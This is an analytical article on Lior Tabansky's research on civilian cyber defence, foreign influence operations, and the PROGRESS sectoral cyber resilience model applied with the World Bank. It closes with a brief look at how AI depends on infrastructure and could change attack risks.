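In 2017 Tabansky said that the main responsibility for national defence "should be the defence organisations". In 2020 he praised Israel's decision to give civilian cyber defence to an agency outside the military, saying that this reduced the tension between security and basic freedoms. He also thought it "far from certain" that armed forces could protect society from foreign cyber threats at all.

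There are good reasons to have civilians, rather than the military, defend civilian networks. A utility's own engineers know which systems they can safely shut down, and a specialist electricity or water regulator can learn this from them more easily than a soldier can. Military access to private networks would also let the armed forces see citizens' communications, which democracies normally try to prevent. In the National Interest essay, Tabansky agreed that a military approach does not suit civilian targets, but he suspected that defence officials could use this as an excuse to avoid change.

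In the 2020 article he also explained why armed forces concentrate on their own networks. He used the term "theory of victory" for an account of how a particular use of force is supposed to win a war. An army that expects to win with tanks needs only enough cyber security to keep the tanks operating. One that expects to win by manipulating an enemy's political decisions through social media would give cyber operations a much larger role. He argued that most military cyber security protects the existing way of fighting, so it has little to do with hospitals or power companies.

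He considered two Israeli models that might change this. One is the "campaign between wars", a continuous series of limited operations that weaken an enemy's capabilities without seeking a decisive victory. He thought this suited cyber defence, where experts never promise complete protection and try to reduce the threat over time through intelligence, layered defences and pre-emptive action, but he found it "highly unclear" whether the army thought about cyber security this way. The other is air dominance. Seeking similar control of cyberspace would require the army to change drastically. *Consistency of Civil-Military Relations in the Israel Defense Forces* (Segell, 2021) found that the army ranks cyber alongside conventional, guerrilla and unconventional threats and that its routine posture is defensive, though this does not necessarily mean that it protects civilian networks.

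Tabansky comes closest to resolving the tension in his views with a choice he put to Western military leaders. A country could let its armed forces operate inside domestic civilian networks and accept a different balance between security and liberty, or it could cut conventional forces and spend the money on new civilian organisations. If he would accept the civilian option, the failure would be that no organisation, military or civilian, has both the job and the resources to oppose a foreign state, not that the defence ministry lacks responsibility. That argument is easier to defend, but it depends less on research into why armies resist change and more on how governments divide their budgets.

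### Influence operations through social media

Tabansky also studied attacks on opinion rather than machinery. In October 2017 he gave a lecture in Lithuania, co-hosted by the country's defence ministry, on influence operations, which are attempts by a foreign state to manipulate public debate and political decisions. The abstract in Vilnius University's announcement, *Public Lecture by Lior Tabansky*, raised the possibility that pro-Russian operations on social media partly explained why Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 surprised the West.

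He was more cautious in *Cybered Influence Operations* (2017), a paper for the Norwegian Atlantic Committee. He divided Western fears into three claims: that online influence is a potent source of power, that Russia uses it against democracies, and that it seriously threatens core Western interests. He accepted the first two and found the third unproven.

His best evidence that online messages can change behaviour was a Facebook experiment on the day of the 2010 American congressional elections. About 60 million users saw a message encouraging them to vote, with pictures of friends who said they had voted. Another 611,000 saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. The researchers matched 6.3 million users to voting records and estimated that the version with pictures produced 340,000 extra votes, most of them because the effect spread between friends. The version without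 pictures did not raise turnout.

A foreign government trying to divide people has a harder task than someone encouraging them to vote, because most people already approve of voting. Tabansky made this point and added that outsiders make language mistakes and misunderstand local culture. Hamas tried to frighten Israelis with videos in heavily accented Hebrew, but the public laughed at them.

Tabansky relied partly on the "Lisa case" of January 2016 as evidence of Russian activity. A 13-year-old Russian-German girl in Berlin disappeared for 30 hours and said that migrants had abducted her. Police established that she had been with a friend, but Russian television reported that the authorities were hiding a rape. Far-right groups spread the story, demonstrators gathered outside the chancellor's office, and Russia's foreign minister criticised the German police. The case is good evidence of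 a coordinated campaign but weaker evidence of its effect, because Germans were already arguing fiercely about migration after the mass assaults in Cologne on New Year's Eve.

Tabansky's main objection was that officials assumed messages change attitudes and changed attitudes lead to action. He cited the sociologist Richard LaPiere, who visited 251 hotels and restaurants around the United States with a Chinese couple in the 1930s. Only one turned them away. When LaPiere later wrote to the same businesses, more than 90 per cent of the 128 that replied said they would not accept Chinese guests. The gap is large, although the people who replied may not have been those who served the couple. Tabansky found that no affected country had published a reliable measurement of what Russian operations did to attitudes or behaviour, and he doubted that any had tried. He warned that governments that overestimated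 the threat might damage the liberties they meant to protect.

Tabansky based the paper on Karl Popper's rule that a scientific claim must be one that evidence could refute. His forecast that same year of a shift in world power does not meet that standard, because he gave no date for the shift and did not say how to recognise it.

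## Cyber resilience measured by sector, and its extension to AI

Tabansky's dissertation explains why states leave civilian networks exposed, but it gives an energy minister little help in deciding what to fix first. By 2021 he was working on that problem with engineers at Tel Aviv University. They developed PROGRESS (Promoting Global Resilience for Sectors), a method for assessing the cyber defences of a whole industry, including its regulators and suppliers.

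PROGRESS is a capability maturity model, a scale for judging how well developed a set of practices is and what to improve next. Most such models in cyber security rate one organisation, and a few, such as the University of Oxford's, rate a country. The World Bank's *Sectoral Cybersecurity Maturity Model* (2023), which Tabansky helped to prepare, points out that even the few models made for a particular sector rate its operators one at a time. A country could therefore have a sound national strategy and good ratings for every power company without anybody noticing that all the companies rely on the same maintenance contractor.

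### Why strong firms can form a weak sector

Robustness is a system's capacity to keep working during a disruption, while resilience is its capacity to restore its functions afterwards and adapt so that the same failure is less likely. A power station with strict access rules and a spare control room is robust. If attackers get in anyway, its resilience depends on clean backups, trained engineers and replacement parts, many of which come from outside the station. However, the World Bank's definition of cyber resilience, which comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes withstanding an attack as well as recovering from it.

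Tabansky and Lichterman (2024), in *PROGRESS*, argued that resilience in a complex system arises from interactions between its parts, so it is hard to predict by studying each part alone. But most cyber security tools measure the robustness of separate firms, departments or applications. Tabansky and Lichterman considered this mismatch one cause of widespread insecurity. In his dissertation, Tabansky had blamed defence establishments that failed to adapt. Both explanations can be true, but they call for different remedies, because a better assessment method will not give a government an organisation that can oppose a foreign state.

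Cascading failures, like the flooded railway in Tabansky's 2011 essay, show why the interactions matter. When a transmission line fails, its current shifts to neighbouring lines. If those lines are already near their limits, safety equipment disconnects them too, and the remaining lines must carry even more. This can happen even if every owner has maintained its own line properly, because the outcome depends on the neighbouring lines' spare capacity, which an inspection of one line does not reveal.

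Firms can also fail together because they share a supplier. The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. Three generators each face a 10 per cent risk per year that attackers will disable them, and these risks are independent. All three use the same software vendor, and there is a 2 per cent yearly risk that attackers will compromise the vendor and disable all three through it. The country loses all three if attackers compromise the vendor, or if they do not but succeed against each generator separately:

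0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10³ ≈ 0.021, or about 2.1 per cent.

| | Risk of losing all three | Risk of losing a given generator |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.1% | 11.8% |
| Halve each generator's own risk | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| Halve the vendor's risk | 1.1% | 10.9% |

A government worried about a national blackout should start by improving the vendor's security, which nearly halves the risk of losing all three generators. The owner of one generator has more reason to improve security at its own plant, because that cuts its risk of an outage by almost five percentage points, compared with less than one for better security at the vendor. An owner that follows an ordinary company assessment can therefore spend money sensibly and still leave the country almost as exposed to a blackout as before.

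The example covers only the chance of failure, not how quickly engineers could restart the generators, which is the part that concerns resilience.

### How an assessment works

An assessment begins with a map of the organisations that keep a sector running. Assessors have to settle the boundaries early, for instance whether to study all energy or only electricity. Tel Aviv University's *PROGRESS Methodology* divides the organisations into four groups, which it calls dimensions of operation. In electricity they are:

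- Key entities: the companies that generate, transmit and distribute power, which are often monopolies.
- Sectoral supervisors: the energy ministry, the electricity regulator and other bodies with authority over the companies, such as environmental agencies.
- The supply chain: fuel suppliers, equipment makers, and firms that provide professional services or security monitoring.
- National cybersecurity capacity: bodies outside the sector that it may need, including the agency for critical infrastructure, the intelligence services, the police and forensic experts.

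Assessors then examine each group against the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used American standard. The functions are to govern (set policy and assign roles), identify (know which assets and dependencies matter), protect, detect, respond and recover. Four groups and six functions make a grid of 24 cells. The assessors consider the same 46 topics for all four groups.

The cell for the supply chain and recovery, for example, might cover whether a turbine manufacturer could send engineers and clean software within days of an attack. The cell for national capacity and detection might cover whether the intelligence services warn power companies about foreign hackers. Tabansky's dissertation described the lack of a state body with the job and the means to defend civilian networks. A country with this gap should show a weakness in national capacity.

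The assessors fill the grid with evidence from documents, interviews and focus groups, and present it as a heat map. They then turn the gaps into a roadmap, a list of improvements in order of priority. According to Tel Aviv University's *Promoting Global Cyber Resilience for Sectors and Society Cyber Capability Maturity Model* (2021), the process takes two months and ends with two workshops where the team shares its findings and refines the recommendations. Regulators, operators and suppliers have to talk to one another, which the university considers a benefit in itself. These discussions also fit Tabansky's interest in meta-governance, since no single body can order all of them to carry out the roadmap.

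The 2021 grid had 20 cells and used five areas of practice (organisation, process, people, tools and compliance) instead of the six NIST functions used now. The change should suit companies that already report their security in NIST's terms, but a ministry that had used the 2021 grid could not repeat the exercise today and compare the results cell by cell.

A more serious limitation is that the grid rates groups of organisations, not the links between them. The generators and their vendor in the illustration above could all score well, and the heat map would not show that one attack could disable all three generators. The assessors would have to notice this while mapping the sector or interviewing its staff. Links were more prominent in the 2021 version, where the dimensions now covering the supply chain and national capacity were called "within-sector links" and "external links". The university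 still tells assessors to study how regulators interact with operators, but how well an assessment captures dependence between firms depends heavily on the team's skill.

### The World Bank's model

PROGRESS has had most of its practical influence through the World Bank, which lends to developing countries. The Bank's digital development team prepared its sectoral model with Tabansky and Eynan Lichterman, a cyber security expert on Tel Aviv University's research team, and released it as a consultation draft in June 2023. The university's *Global Impact* describes the model as the Bank's main tool for protecting critical infrastructure.

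The Bank's version is simpler, with three groups of organisations (national bodies, supervisors and key entities) and five areas of practice: governance, risk management, security measures, capacity building and incident response. An assessment therefore produces 15 scores. Suppliers have no group of their own, but assessors may include the most important ones among the key entities. This saves work, but a weak supplier is easier to overlook when its results are part of a score for large operators.

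Each score runs from 1 to 5, on a scale the Bank adapted from Oxford's model for nations. At level 1 there is no visible plan or commitment from leaders. At level 2 some work has begun, but it is disorganised or too recent to judge. Level 3 requires evidence that the work is improving security, level 4 requires priorities based on defined goals, and level 5 requires ways to adapt as threats and technology change. Assessors do not combine the 15 scores into one. A large difference between groups in the same area can point to a problem. If the regulator scored 4 for incident response and the power companies scored 2, the regulator's plans might not be reaching the people who must carry them out.

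The World Bank's manual includes sample assessors' notes on governance at the national level. In this invented case, officials understand the sector's risks and there is evidence that their policies are effective, but nobody has made clear who does what within the sector, and there is no formal coordination. The team gives a score of 2. Another team could reasonably have chosen 3, because effective work is already in place. The Bank intends the process to be objective and repeatable, but the manual describes no test of whether separate teams would give the same sector the same scores.

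The Bank treats the scores as a way to present results and the recommendations as the main product. Each recommendation should state who is responsible, when to start, what might get in the way and what effect to expect. Small differences in scoring therefore matter less, though the recommendations rest on the same judgements as the scores.

Assessors talk to people instead of using questionnaires in which companies rate themselves. Participants speak on the understanding that nobody will attribute their remarks to a person or an organisation. The manual warns that staff may speak less freely when their regulator is in the room, and suggests small interviews for sensitive subjects.

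It deals with dependence between organisations partly by having assessors check whether national authorities keep an up-to-date list of critical infrastructure and its dependencies. This is a sensible check, but the list can still omit a supplier that nobody realised was important.

### Evidence from the field

Between 2021 and 2023, Tel Aviv University and the Bank worked in 11 countries. They assessed health care in Georgia, telecommunications in Sierra Leone, electricity in Tajikistan and financial services in eight West African countries, from Senegal to Niger. The laboratory's brochure, *Advancing Cyber Resilience for Sustainable Digital Transformation*, gives the total as 12 but does not name the countries.

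Eight of the programme's eleven countries are in West Africa and share a currency and a central bank. In its acknowledgements, the World Bank thanks that central bank and the monetary union rather than eight separate governments. As a test of whether the method works in different settings, the programme is therefore closer to four cases than to eleven.

*Making PROGRESS* (Tabansky, Cornish and Lichterman, 2025), an article in the Journal of Cyber Policy, reported that the fieldwork had produced specific recommendations and that these were being carried out. If so, officials found the advice useful enough to act on, but this is not yet evidence that attacks on those sectors do less damage or that services recover faster. The article also concluded that the evidence supports a sectoral approach in both advanced and developing economies. The theory may apply to both, but the reported fieldwork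 took place in emerging and low-income economies. Completing an assessment in two months would be harder in a rich country with several competing grid operators and hundreds of suppliers.

No country's full set of scores appears to be public. There are good reasons to keep them secret, since an attacker could use a detailed heat map to decide where to start, and the people interviewed spoke in confidence. But without the scores, outsiders cannot check whether the recommendations follow from the findings.

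No study seems to compare assessed sectors with similar unassessed ones, either. Researchers could compare how often cyber incidents interrupted services in each, and how long recovery took, before and after the assessments. The Bank did not design its scores for ranking countries, but researchers could still compare outages. Its manual recommends a follow-up one to five years after each assessment to find out which measures the sector adopted and what difference they made. Enough time has passed for the 2022 and 2023 assessments, but neither the Bank nor the university appears to have published a follow-up.

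There is little evidence that the Bank's model has been used more widely since 2023. Tel Aviv University cites a 2024 completion report on a Korean-funded programme that helped publicise the model, and a consultant's June 2026 LinkedIn post about applying it to land administration in Laos. The laboratory does not certify who uses the model, and further work depends on whether borrowing governments want it.

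Tel Aviv University's *Publications & Resources* lists a 2025 handbook chapter by David Katz and Tabansky on cyber security in water, sanitation and hygiene, and what it means for countries that share water. The university says PROGRESS can assess sectors that extend across borders, but water is not among the four sectors it lists as assessed. A shared river would be hard to assess because it would involve two sets of regulators and perhaps two governments that distrust each other.

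Most of the people reporting that PROGRESS works also designed it. The laboratory also provides assessments and advice, and it calls governments and development banks "customers" in its brochure. One of Tabansky's co-authors works at a private firm. An evaluation by people with no stake in future assessments would therefore be more informative than another favourable account from the laboratory.

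### AI as a dependent and as an attacker

Tabansky has published little about AI. In the 2025 article, he and his co-authors wrote that developing countries stand to gain the most from advances in AI and information technology, but that weak cyber security holds back their development. The abstract contains no evidence that developing countries stand to gain more than rich ones, which have more of the electricity, computing and skilled staff that AI requires.

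In Tel Aviv University's *PROGRESS*, which the laboratory updated in May 2026, it argued that because AI systems run on power, data networks, cloud services and their supply chains, the resilience of AI depends on the security of that infrastructure. An AI service does stop when its data centre loses electricity, but securing the infrastructure is not enough. Someone could corrupt the data used to train a model, or trick the model into revealing confidential files, while the power and the network worked perfectly.

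Power companies can also depend on AI providers. If several rely on the same provider for the same task, it becomes a shared vendor like the one in the illustration. Assessors could already consider this dependence as part of the supply chain.

The laboratory is extending PROGRESS to assess AI capability as well, but in May 2026 it described this work as "in progress and not yet published". Tel Aviv University's website still had the same statement in July. Since then, there seems to have been no newer version and no interview in English or Hebrew in which Tabansky explains the extension, so it is unclear whether the new model will cover attacks on AI systems themselves or only the infrastructure they run on.

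AI needs secure infrastructure, but it can also be used to attack infrastructure. If it made attacks easier, it could change which improvements a sector needs most. Suppose AI raised each generator's own risk in the illustration from 10 to 30 per cent and left the vendor's at 2 per cent. The risk of losing all three generators would rise to 4.6 per cent. Halving the generators' own risk would reduce that to 2.3 per cent, while halving the vendor's would reduce it only to 3.7 per cent, so securing the generators would become the better investment. If AI raised the vendor's risk in the same proportion, the vendor would remain the priority. Either way, a roadmap from 2022 depends on assumptions about attackers that may no longer hold, and waiting up to five years for a follow-up looks risky.

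Tabansky has no known publications or interviews on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The laboratory's publication list contains nothing on the subject either, so there is no basis for attributing a position to him.
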